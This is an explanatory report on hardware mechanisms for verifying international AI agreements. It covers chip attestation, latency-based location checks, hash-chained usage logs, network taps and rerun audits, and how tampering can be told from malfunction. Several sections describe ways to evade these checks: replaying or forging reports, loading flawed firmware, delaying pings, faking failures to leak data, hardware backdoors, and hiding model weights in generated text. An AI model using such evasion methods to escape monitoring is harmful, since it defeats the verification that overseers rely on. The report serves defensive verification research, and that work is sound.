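# Telling tampering from malfunction in hardware that verifies how AI chips are used

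## What AI chips would report and why a bad report is ambiguous

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in or attached to an AI chip that report on, prove or limit what the chip does. Researchers have proposed them mainly so that rival states can check each other's compliance with an agreement to restrain AI development. These mechanisms break, and a broken one can give the same reading as one that somebody has tampered with. Telling the two apart is called the attribution problem, and nobody has yet settled how to do it for AI chips.

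Suppose a data center with 20,000 AI chips operates under such an agreement. Every night, software collects a signed measurement of each chip's firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls the chip, and compares it with an approved value. One night 19,999 chips pass and one fails. The chip designer NVIDIA already offers its data center customers a service, Fleet Intelligence, that runs a similar check daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail for each chip.

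If one chip can't prove that it is running approved code, the company that runs the site will probably suspect a board replacement that afternoon or a chip that is wearing out. It will want to swap the part and resume work. The other side's inspectors don't know about the repair, but they know that a government with forbidden work to hide might well start by changing the code on a single chip to see whether anyone noticed. If the company swaps the part before they arrive, they will wonder why it was in a hurry to remove it. The company may wonder why they need to see the inside of its data center over one bad chip.

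### The two parties, and why chips

The verifier is the side that inspects, which may be a rival state or an international inspectorate. The operator is the side whose chips it checks, either a single company or a government that binds the companies on its territory. Technical papers usually call the operator the prover, a term that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) took from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes as a worst case that the operator is a government and all its companies, working together to break the rules in secret. It also assumes that the verifier is just as united and wants to steal the operator's models, code and training data. The risk of theft makes every bad report harder to interpret,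 because it gives the operator an honest reason to keep inspectors out.

It is still undecided what such an agreement would limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered a ban on training runs above a certain size, which first requires knowing where the chips are. Baker and colleagues add rules that would halt work on a model while it poses unmanageable risks, or restrict large models built for military purposes. Cankaya also lists requiring approval before any AI system is deployed, even inside the company that made it, and blacklisting uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. A cap on computation is the easiest of these to put into numbers, and the European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But regulators there still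 depend on figures that developers report themselves, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Chips offer a way to check such figures because large-scale AI is physically hard to hide. Training a leading model takes buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can withhold advanced chips, and inspectors can in principle count the operations that chips perform. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and send. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also stress that few companies make the hardware and that high-end data center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules about them would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry. Baker and colleagues focus only on activities that use thousands of such chips for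 months.

The argument has weakened because better algorithms keep lowering the computation needed for a given ability, and Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Monitoring under an agreement might therefore have to cover many smaller sites as well as the few giant ones, which would mean more devices and more faults.

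### Five families of mechanism

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running, which the recipient checks against approved values. The nightly check in the example is an attestation. NVIDIA already supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, though not on the older Hopper generation. Google and Amazon sell protected computing environments of the same general kind, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that their main services for running AI models do not extend this protection to customers. No attestation on the market would withstand a government with unrestricted physical access to the chip, and Ansari classes developing one that would as a research problem.

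Logging means keeping a record of the work that chips did, using counters on the chip or devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The contents can stay private if the verifier receives only a commitment, a short cryptographic hash that fixes a record without revealing it. Cloud companies already keep billing and usage records, and NVIDIA's H100 chip has counters for operations and memory accesses, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Logs that a hostile state could rely on are still at the design stage. Cankaya's network taps are part of a draft architecture that would use mostly off-the-shelf parts, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to capture evidence of everything that enters or leaves a cluster.

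A usage limit stops or slows a chip that lacks current permission to run. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a regulator must keep renewing a chip's license, and the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance if the license lapses. Intel has already sold processors with features that a license unlocks, but usage limits for AI chips remain a proposal. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

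Protective enclosures guard the other mechanisms against physical tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps a trace of interference that an inspector can find later, while a tamper-responsive one reacts automatically, for example by erasing the chip's keys or blowing tiny fuses that permanently disable it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version, with a secure processor sealed in beside the AI chip, could probably be designed and tested in under two years. In April 2026, Ansari still classed it as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

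Location checks, which have advanced fastest, estimate where a chip is from how long it takes to answer a distant server, since no signal travels faster than light. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that NVIDIA's version gives a position about as precise as other internet services can provide. NVIDIA's fleet software was optional for customers when it was announced in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said that it would require the software, Fleet Intelligence, for cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. It also said that the service covered more than 100,000 data center chips, roughly the number O'Gara and colleagues give for training one leading model. Congress is still considering whether to make location checks compulsory. The chip industry's trade association called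 the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says that a congressman who supports the bill recalls NVIDIA staff telling him privately that of course they could do it.

So two of the five families exist as products, one exists only as separate components, and usage limits and enclosures for AI chips are still mostly proposals. Even the products serve a different purpose from the one they would have under an agreement. Fleet Intelligence helps owners maintain their own machines, and its chain of trust ends at NVIDIA, an American company. Cankaya proposes that each side distrust any chip it did not make at home, even after inspecting it. As a result, there is almost no record of how these devices fail when one government uses them to monitor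 another.

### Six explanations for one failed chip

The simplest explanation for the failed chip is a random fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping one bit in memory so that the measurement no longer matches. Such errors are very rare for any one device. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, one putting the rate at up to one error per billion hours of operation and the other at up to thirty. But 20,000 chips together run for about 175 million hours a year. If each chip counts as one device, the higher rate gives about five errors a year, some of which error-correcting memory would catch.

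A bad report may instead come from a defect that was present when the hardware arrived. A weak memory cell can pass every factory test and fail a year later. The defect can also be outside the chip. NVIDIA generates the expected values for its checks along with each firmware build, so an error in one set could make every healthy chip on that build fail the checks.

The people who run the site can also cause a bad report by mistake. NVIDIA mentions misconfigured drivers among the everyday problems of large fleets, and a technician might install a spare board that still has last year's firmware. NVIDIA's check is meant to confirm that a chip's configuration is both "untampered with and up to date", but it returns only a pass or fail, so old firmware and malicious firmware could produce the same failure.

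The operator may be cheating, perhaps by changing the firmware so that certain jobs never reach the log. But a competent cheat would try to pass the check. Cankaya points out that the verifier would notice if the monitoring hardware went silent, so the operator has to make it produce believable false output, and can practice in secret on a replica until the trick works. If cheating did cause the failed check, the attempt probably went wrong.

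The verifier may also have motives to cause a bad report. In Cankaya's design, computers belonging to both sides must agree on a result before it leaves the data center. A verifier's machine could deliberately give a wrong answer to block the release, and the missing result would itself leak one bit of secret information. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to set in advance how many such faults they will accept before becoming suspicious. A verifier might also want to raise an alarm because it could lead to more intrusive inspection, which Baker and colleagues include among the possible responses to an unclear finding.

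Finally, somebody else may have tampered with the chips. Ansari considers the most serious threat from states to be a backdoor that is inserted during design, packaging or manufacturing and spreads through a whole production run. A government outside the agreement that wanted it to fail could use such a backdoor to make chips fail their checks when it chose, leaving the two parties to accuse each other. The backdoor might be impossible to find afterwards. Cankaya cites researchers who built one by changing only the trace impurities in the silicon, without adding circuitry, which makes it nearly impossible to see even under an electron microscope. Tampering with an insider's help would be much simpler, since a bribed guard could leave a server rack unlocked for ten minutes.

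### False alarms, missed detections and the dilemma

All six explanations fit the same reading. A checking system can signal tampering when none took place (a false alarm) or give no signal when tampering did take place (a missed detection), and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating a computation when its result is badly off, which is sensible against cosmic rays because they rarely flip the same bit twice. But if the verifier dropped every failure that did not recur, an operator could run altered firmware for an hour, restore the original and pass the second check.

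The number of checks makes false alarms hard to avoid. The example data center performs 7.3 million nightly checks a year, so even if only one in a million fails for an innocent reason, inspectors will face about seven unexplained failures a year. The real rates are mostly unknown. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Software that recognizes training from a cluster's power and network use has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it. The 95% figure also does not separate false alarms from missed detections, a distinction that matters a great deal in an agreement between rivals.

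Cankaya points out that a fingerprint mismatch does not show whether the cause was attempted evasion, a cosmic ray, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. This creates a dilemma. If an operator knows it can pass off any anomaly as a malfunction, the threat of being caught deters it much less. If the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

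In response, Cankaya calls for testing before deployment, to learn what the usual false alarms look like and what causes them, and for a procedure, agreed in advance, that requires more and more disclosure until it ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The second request is hard to meet because some faults leave no evidence. The working paper does not supply the procedure, since it treats the content of an investigation as partly a political matter outside its scope. It asks readers which lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control would carry over.

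## Failed attestation and unanswered location checks

In the example data center, the nightly check on the bad chip returned only "fail". The check has several steps, and an inspector who knows which one went wrong can rule out some explanations. The best documented case is NVIDIA's H100, a data center GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip) of the Hopper generation. Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest Hopper chips, but they can attest in Confidential Computing, a mode that hides a cloud customer's data from the company that owns the machines. NVIDIA publishes manuals for customers who use this mode. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced together much of the rest from patents, presentations and experiments on the one component whose source code is public.

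### One attestation, step by step

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses on each chip. The key never changes, so it serves as the chip's identity. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA product. A dead chip can't use its key, and the checking software will report that it found no GPU. A replacement board has a new key. The board will pass NVIDIA's check because it is genuine too, but its key won't be on the verifier's list for that site. The verifier would see the same thing if the operator had moved the original chip to a secret site and put another in its slot.

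When the chip starts, it first runs code that nobody can rewrite. This code loads the next layer of firmware only if that layer carries NVIDIA's signature, a rule known as secure boot. The chip also hashes its firmware and settings. These hashes are called measurements, and the chip uses some of them to derive a second key for signing reports.

With secure boot, an operator can't simply write its own firmware and load it. A cheating operator would find it easier to load an old version of genuine NVIDIA firmware with a known flaw, but a careless technician might install the same version by accident. Some devices have rollback protection, which would stop both by refusing firmware whose version number is too low. *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes this protection and adds that secure boot doesn't fully withstand physical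 attacks.

Next, the verifier sends a challenge, a random 32-byte number that the chip must include in its report. An operator can't pass the check by replaying a recorded report, because it would contain an old number. A wrong number might therefore mean a replay or a software mix-up, such as a late answer to an earlier challenge. NVIDIA advises running the check again. This is a good test because a fresh report will contain the new number, while a recording will fail again.

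The chip replies with a signed report of 64 records, each containing the hash of one component or setting. If even one bit of the report changes afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The Python edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* attributes a bad signature to "corruption, tampering, or a software bug". Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which of two processors on the chip produces the report, because NVIDIA's patents indicate one and a presentation indicates the other. Customers don't need to know which it is, but an inspector trying to explain a bad signature would need to in order to decide which part of the chip to examine.

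The signature is useful only if the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier checks this by following a chain of five certificates from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. An expired certificate may mean only that its end date has passed, while a chain that doesn't lead back to NVIDIA suggests a counterfeit device or a corrupted file. A revoked certificate means that NVIDIA no longer vouches for the chip. The company can also put a certificate on hold, which its software shows as a warning. Under an agreement between rival countries, the revocation check would let an American company make another country's chips fail attestation. Revoking one certificate high in the chain would make every chip below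 it fail, although the result would show revocation as the cause.

Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with approved values. It downloads a reference file for the firmware version the chip reported and another for the driver, the software the server uses to control the chip. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives the same file format for Hopper chips and the newer Blackwell generation. If either file is missing, the check can't finish. If the values differ, somebody may have altered the software, but NVIDIA also lists unsupported versions and a developer mode left on by mistake as possible causes.

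The revocation check and the reference files normally depend on NVIDIA's servers, so a healthy chip can fail attestation because of a broken connection. A data center that keeps its machines off the internet to protect its models would have this problem at every check unless the parties arranged another route. Relying on more than one company adds more points of failure. Intel offers a service that attests Intel processors and NVIDIA chips together, and the service forwards the NVIDIA part to NVIDIA. Intel warns that the customer gets no result if NVIDIA's service is slow or down, and that the challenge may expire during a long delay. An operator with something to hide could cause the same failure by blocking the connection.

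### Silence, unexpected software and bad signatures

A plain "fail" combines results that deserve different weight. The software can already separate them. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists about thirty fields in a full result, including separate entries for the signature, the challenge, the state of each certificate chain and the comparison of measurements. An agreement could require the operator to hand over every field. Most failures could then be sorted into three groups.

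| Outcome | Innocent causes | What tampering would look like | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply, or no result | Dead chip, driver not loaded, network fault, maker's service down | The operator unplugs the chip, moves it or blocks its connection | See whether neighboring chips answer, then ask to see the silent one |
| Valid signature over unexpected software | Old or unsupported firmware, developer mode, repaired hardware, faulty reference file | The operator loads firmware with a known flaw or changes the security settings | Find which records differ and whether they match any known release |
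| Invalid signature | Data corrupted on the way, software bug, failing chip | Somebody edits the report, or an imitation device answers | Send a new challenge |

A chip's failure to respond on one night is the weakest evidence of the three, since many ordinary faults cause it. It is also the easiest option for a cheat, who can always switch off a chip that would otherwise fail the check. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's design protects the secrecy and integrity of data but doesn't cover attacks that only stop the chip from working, so pulling the chip out of its server doesn't count as a breach. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who will notice the outage and complain, but a verifier has to care because a chip that has stopped responding may be working somewhere else. If the operator can produce the dead chip and its key matches the records, most of the suspicion goes away,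 but producing the chip won't settle the matter if the part that holds the key has failed.

The verifier learns much more from a valid signature over unexpected software. Unless somebody has stolen the key, the verifier knows that a genuine chip produced the report and was in an unapproved state at the time. The verifier can also learn what differed. One version of NVIDIA's results lists every mismatched record, with the value found and the value expected. If the unexpected value belongs to last year's firmware, the operator should have a work order showing who installed it and when. A value that belongs to no known release is more serious, though the cause may still be harmless.

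NVIDIA has published a case in which a repair could be mistaken for tampering. Some Hopper chips develop memory faults. Rather than replace the chips, NVIDIA blows fuses to permanently disable the faulty memory channels. The chips then work normally, but the repair changes their measurements. Older drivers did not recognize the new values as legitimate, so repaired chips could fail attestation with the same mismatch error that altered software would produce. NVIDIA named five affected driver versions and told customers to upgrade. It also suggested showing the advisory to their security teams to confirm that nobody had broken in.

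A customer who trusts NVIDIA can stop there. A rival government would have only the manufacturer's word that such repairs exist, and still wouldn't know whether this particular chip had one. Upgrading the driver and checking again wouldn't settle the question, because the new driver overwrites the old one along with any tampering. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users with a mismatch to reset the device, reload the driver and run the check again, which may fix a fault but has the same drawback. Under an agreement, the operator would need to save the failing report and a copy of the installed software before trying either. The verifier could then see whether the records that differ are the same ones that differ on a chip with a documented repair.

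A single invalid signature is weak evidence of tampering. A competent cheat without the key knows that a forged report will fail and would do better to send nothing. Corruption on the network usually disappears at the next attempt. If the signature stays invalid through many fresh challenges, the likely causes are failing hardware, a software bug, or a device other than the expected chip. Anyone who can alter traffic between the chip and the verifier can also spoil a signature without touching the chip, so the suspects include outsiders and the verifier's own staff. Repeating the check over a different connection would help rule out this kind of interference.

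Passing attestation does not prove compliance either. Researchers showed in 2025 that physical access can undermine attestation on some commercial processors.

### What a prompt reply proves about location

Location checks time the same kind of signed reply to a challenge from a landmark, a server in a known place. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), preferred this method to satellite positioning, partly because equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal. The report estimated that setting up and running such a system for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence combines communication delays with other data from the servers.

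The arithmetic is short. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of reply time allows at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose the verifier has a landmark 40 km from the example data center and suspects that the operator has a secret site 1,500 km away. On Monday a chip replies in 1 millisecond, so it is within 100 km of the landmark. It can't be at the secret site, because a signal would need at least 15 milliseconds to get there and back. On Tuesday the same chip takes 30 milliseconds. It could now be anywhere within 3,000 km, an area that contains both the data center and the secret site. On Wednesday it doesn't reply, and the verifier learns nothing about where it is. (A very cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond,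 which makes each distance half as large again but leaves all three conclusions the same.)

A prompt reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near, but a late one is little evidence that it is far away, because congestion, a detour after a cable break or a busy server can each add 29 milliseconds. The IAPS report treats a sudden change in a chip's usual delay as a reason to investigate further, and notes that changes in a data center's connections could also cause it.

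Innocent faults can delay a reply, but they can't make a signal travel faster than light, so the verifier can send a hundred challenges and use the fastest reply. If the chip is still in place and the connection is working roughly normally, at least one reply will probably be fast enough to resolve the doubt raised by the earlier failed check. It won't show where the chip was during that check, however, so the verifier has to send challenges at times the operator can't predict.

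More landmarks can also help reveal a move. If the chip has moved to the secret site and replies without added delay, a landmark near that site will receive faster replies, and a sufficiently fast one would prove the move. An operator could prevent this by delaying every reply. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that the delay would be noticeable, because the chip's possible area would become suspiciously large and might cover the whole globe. That argument is persuasive when one chip's replies slow down and those of its 19,999 neighbors on the same network don't. If replies from the whole site slow down, a damaged cable is a more plausible explanation, and the operator's network supplier should have a record of the damage.

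The IAPS report puts the precision of location checks at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and circumstances. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A verifier can get a narrower estimate than the speed of light alone allows by assuming that traffic moves at the usual speed of the public internet. But the IAPS report warns that an operator with private fiber can beat that speed, which would make a distant chip look closer. Private fiber can't beat the speed of light, so an agreement should base any accusation on that limit and treat the narrower estimates as leads.

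### Pings compared with inspectors

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five kinds of method for locating exported chips: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and automatic geolocation, which includes pings. It was written as Congress considered the location-check bill, the Chip Security Act. The report judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, and every other method fell short on security. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

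The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Even so, Feldgoise said pings have serious limitations and recommended supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up on a lead.

That is a strong result for smuggling, where the main difficulty is finding missing chips among a very large number. Verifying an agreement between governments is harder. A smuggler can't usually call on a state's laboratories to attack the chip, and officials chasing smugglers can tolerate a fair number of false leads because each one takes only some time. Measuring chips found per dollar also favors cheap, frequent checks and leaves out what an inspector learns by opening the rack and finding that a silent chip has burned out. The follow-up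 visit may well be more useful for attribution than the ping that prompted it.

### Recognizing a chip without its key

A ping locates whatever device holds the key. If an operator could copy the key out of the chip, a decoy in the data center could answer while the real chip worked elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to solve this problem by recognizing the chip from tiny manufacturing differences.

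One test makes the processing units on a GPU race each other to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach the counter differs from one chip to another, and the record of that order is the chip's fingerprint. The verifier chooses a starting number for each run, called a seed, which changes the race so that an operator can't reuse an old answer. The verifier would record fingerprints for many seeds before the chip was sold and ask for one of them later.

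Tee and Happel rented 24 NVIDIA H200 chips through a cloud service and ran the test 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the reference set and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match from two runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

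Those figures are good for a first attempt, but a large data center would still get many alarms. An error rate of 1.2% across 20,000 chips means 240 wrong identifications a night. Two runs might bring that down to zero, but the bottom of the confidence interval still allows 300. The task also gets harder with more chips, because each one has more similar chips it could be mistaken for. Tee and Happel expect the verifier would need to collect more fingerprints per chip to maintain accuracy.

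Timing is another difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the verifier has to subtract from the reply time before working out the distance. An operator that could finish the run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge the danger of faster or simulated answers and leave it to future attempts to break the system.

The researchers who developed the fingerprint test did not check whether a chip's fingerprint survives ageing, transport, power cycling or changes in temperature. NVIDIA doesn't publish the details of how its chips work inside, so they developed the test largely by trial and error, and there is little theory to predict how a fingerprint would change as a chip wears. They suggest modeling any drift, or recording each chip's fingerprints under a range of conditions before sale. Until somebody does that, a mismatch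 could mean either that the operator has swapped the chip or that the same chip has aged or is running hotter.

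## Missing logs and records that do not match

Attestation and location checks describe a chip only at the moment of the check, so the verifier needs a log to find out what the chip did between checks. Part of the log may be missing, or two records that should agree may differ. Many harmless events cause gaps. Contradictions are rarer and can prove that some device misbehaved, although they seldom prove why.

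### How to build a log that reveals gaps

The usual design is a hash chain. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, described one for networks of computers whose owners don't trust each other. Each entry has a number and a hash that covers both the entry itself and the previous hash:

hash of entry = H(previous hash, entry number, entry type, H(contents))

Here H is the hash function. Altering entry 500 changes its hash and therefore every later one. At intervals the device signs the number and hash of its latest entry and sends them to the other side, which commits the device to everything it has logged so far. If the device can't later produce entries that yield the signed hash, the other side has evidence that any outsider can check.

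A usage log for AI chips would also need a timestamp on each entry, and heartbeats, which are entries that the device writes at fixed intervals even when nothing is happening. Without heartbeats, the log of an idle chip looks the same as the log of a chip whose recorder has died. (PeerReview has no heartbeats and instead challenges computers that have gone quiet.)

Suppose a recorder in the example data center sends a heartbeat entry every minute, and one night nothing arrives between 2:10 and 2:40. The last entry before the gap is number 4,118. If the next entry received is 4,119, the recorder wrote nothing for half an hour. A power cut or a crash could cause that, but so could a technician pulling the plug. If the next entry received is 4,149, the recorder kept working and 30 entries went missing after they were written. The operator may still have copies, and the hash chain will show whether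 they match the originals. If there are no copies, a failed disk could still explain the loss, but the operator can't claim that the entries never existed. This test works only if entries are numbered consecutively. Haeberlen and colleagues allow gaps in the numbering, so a usage log would need a stricter rule.

Two signed entries contradict each other if they have the same number, say 4,119, but different contents. The recorder must have produced two versions of its history. One may have been meant for the inspectors and the other for the operator, but a recorder could also reuse a number after crashing and restoring itself from an old backup. The verifier should therefore ask for the restart records before it accuses anyone.

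### Network taps and random audits

A log that a chip keeps about itself is only as reliable as the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording data on the cables between a cluster and the outside world instead. A network tap on each cable hashes the passing data in groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fiber, gives the operator a copy of the tap's output to confirm that it contains only hashes. The verifier and the operator each timestamp the hashes on arrival. The tap doesn't add timestamps itself because their last digits could carry hidden information, as Cankaya's working paper explains.

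The operator stores the data behind the hashes and recomputes each hash from its own copy. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The data never leaves the site and goes into an isolated group of at least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each computer compares the data with the hashes, reruns the AI computation and checks whether the agreement allows that kind of work.

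Cankaya lists three conditions that end an audit early. The first is that the operator can't supply the data, or supplies data that doesn't match the hash. The operator then fails the challenge outright, even if a disk failed, because it could have kept a second copy. It could also have checked the hash when it was produced, and would have noticed then if a faulty tap had made it wrong. If it didn't complain at the time, it has little basis for blaming the tap months later.

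An audit also stops when the rerun's output differs from the one on record. The operator may have described the job's settings wrongly, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the job may not have been what the operator claimed. Cankaya treats a mismatch only as grounds for investigation.

The last condition is a disagreement among the auditing computers. The audit then produces no result, and the disagreement triggers its own investigation. It is poor evidence against the operator's chips, because the immediate problem is that at least one auditing computer is wrong. Different processors can also round numbers differently, so the computers can disagree without tampering or malfunction unless the parties have specified the arithmetic beforehand.

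The hashes themselves could also have a gap if the operator drops some on their way to the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the taps sign a running summary of all hashes so far, which would expose the loss much as a numbered chain would.

### Proof against a device and suspicion of a silent one

Researchers in distributed computing call a wrong message a fault of commission and a missing message a fault of omission. PeerReview marks a computer as "exposed" when there is signed proof that it did something a correct computer would never do. It marks a computer that fails to answer only as "suspected", because a slow network looks the same from outside, and it removes the mark when the computer answers. Haeberlen and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, no correct computer is ever exposed and none stays suspected forever.

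By this standard, the two versions of entry 4,119 are commission and the silent half hour is omission. A cheating operator can pass off deliberate silence as a hardware failure because real failures are common. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, which would mean about ten a day in the example data center. Because the operator can fake failures, it could also send roughly a kilobit of secret information a day by choosing when to interrupt its responses. The paper recommends screening for suspicious failure rates.

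The distinction is less useful when the recorder may be broken. PeerReview counts a computer as faulty whether its hardware failed, an attacker took it over or its owner tampered with it. Exposure therefore proves that the computer deviated but does not show why. That is enough when the only goal is to isolate bad machines on a network, but rivals who have made an agreement also need to know whether anyone meant to cheat.

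A valid signature doesn't show that a log entry is correct, because a recorder with failing memory can sign a wrong entry. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit with the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its messages may follow every rule, and only other stations nearby can show that it is wrong. Similarly, a usage recorder may follow every rule and still misreport what its chips did, and only other measurements of those chips can reveal the error.

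Cankaya proposes building each tap from several devices with different supply chains, all hashing the same traffic. If one device's hashes differ from the rest, the fault is probably in that device. If all the devices' hashes match each other but not the operator's data, the fault is probably on the operator's side. A second recorder also helps when hashes stop arriving. If one recorder stops and the other keeps sending, the verifier still has its record and the problem is confined to one recorder. If both stop, the cause may be a cut cable or a shared power supply, and the verifier can again only suspect tampering.

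### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

PeerReview assumes that a correct computer always gives the same output for the same input. AI chips often don't, because they round after every addition and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 to get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

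Real chips keep many more digits, but they also do billions of additions. The order of those additions depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests that a chip processes together, which changes with customer demand. In tests for *Signed but Steerable* (2026), changing the batch size on a GPU shifted results by about one part in ten million with 32-bit numbers and one in ten thousand with 16-bit numbers. Differences this small can still change a language model's answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and when two candidates are almost tied, a tiny shift can change which one ranks higher. Every later token then builds on a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran the same prompt through the same model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

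The type of chip also affects whether outputs match. *Hawkeye* (2026) attributes differences between GPUs to incompletely specified details of NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication units, including how they round and the order in which they add. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that outputs from its system, which was built to give repeatable results, matched every time on GPUs of the same type and never between an A100 and an H100.

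Hardware faults can also cause a mismatch. The EigenAI developers found unexplained differences during testing, traced them to faulty memory, and solved the problem by turning on error correction. Some faults get past such protection and corrupt a result without any error message, so an agreement has to allow for an occasional mismatch that no rerun will reproduce.

### Checking AI output despite rounding differences

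Karvonen and colleagues tried to measure how much disagreement is normal. Language models usually pick tokens using random numbers, so their method gives the operator and the verifier the same seed, the starting number that determines all the random choices. The verifier then feeds the operator's finished answer through its own copy of the model and scores how far each token falls short of the one it would have picked. Because the verifier follows the operator's text, one early mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

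More than 98% of tokens matched on the three models tested, which had 8 to 30 billion parameters. To imitate cheating, the researchers compressed the models to 4-bit numbers, which an operator might do to free capacity for undeclared work. With 300 tokens, they could tell compressed from honest output almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork, with false alarms held to 1%. When they compressed only the model's working memory, detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

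The method did worse when honest operators used different chips. For the largest model, mixing A100 and H200 chips produced enough normal variation to hide a small change in how randomly the model chose its tokens. Testing on matching hardware fixed this. One legitimate software package also differed from the others about as much as the compressed working memory did, and the researchers left it out of their main comparison. Parties to an agreement would also have to exclude such packages before monitoring began, or an operator that innocently used one could appear to be cheating.

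Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, looked for a different offense, stealing a model by encoding its parameters in the choice of words in its output. Their test labels each token safe, suspicious or dangerous. On a 30-billion-parameter model, they reported a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and estimated that the test would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. They note that the test also flags bugs.

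Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token is high if the alarm runs continuously, because a stream of 250 answers with 200 tokens each would produce about five false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) saw this in practice in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine results over time, so the newer team raised the alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. It went off in at least 98% of honest streams on each of four models, and it missed the simpler of two attacks completely.

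Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed a running score that combines weak evidence from many answers:

new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

The score starts at 1. A is 1 if the latest answer contains a mismatch of a chosen kind and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average. If the alarm goes off when the score reaches 200, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

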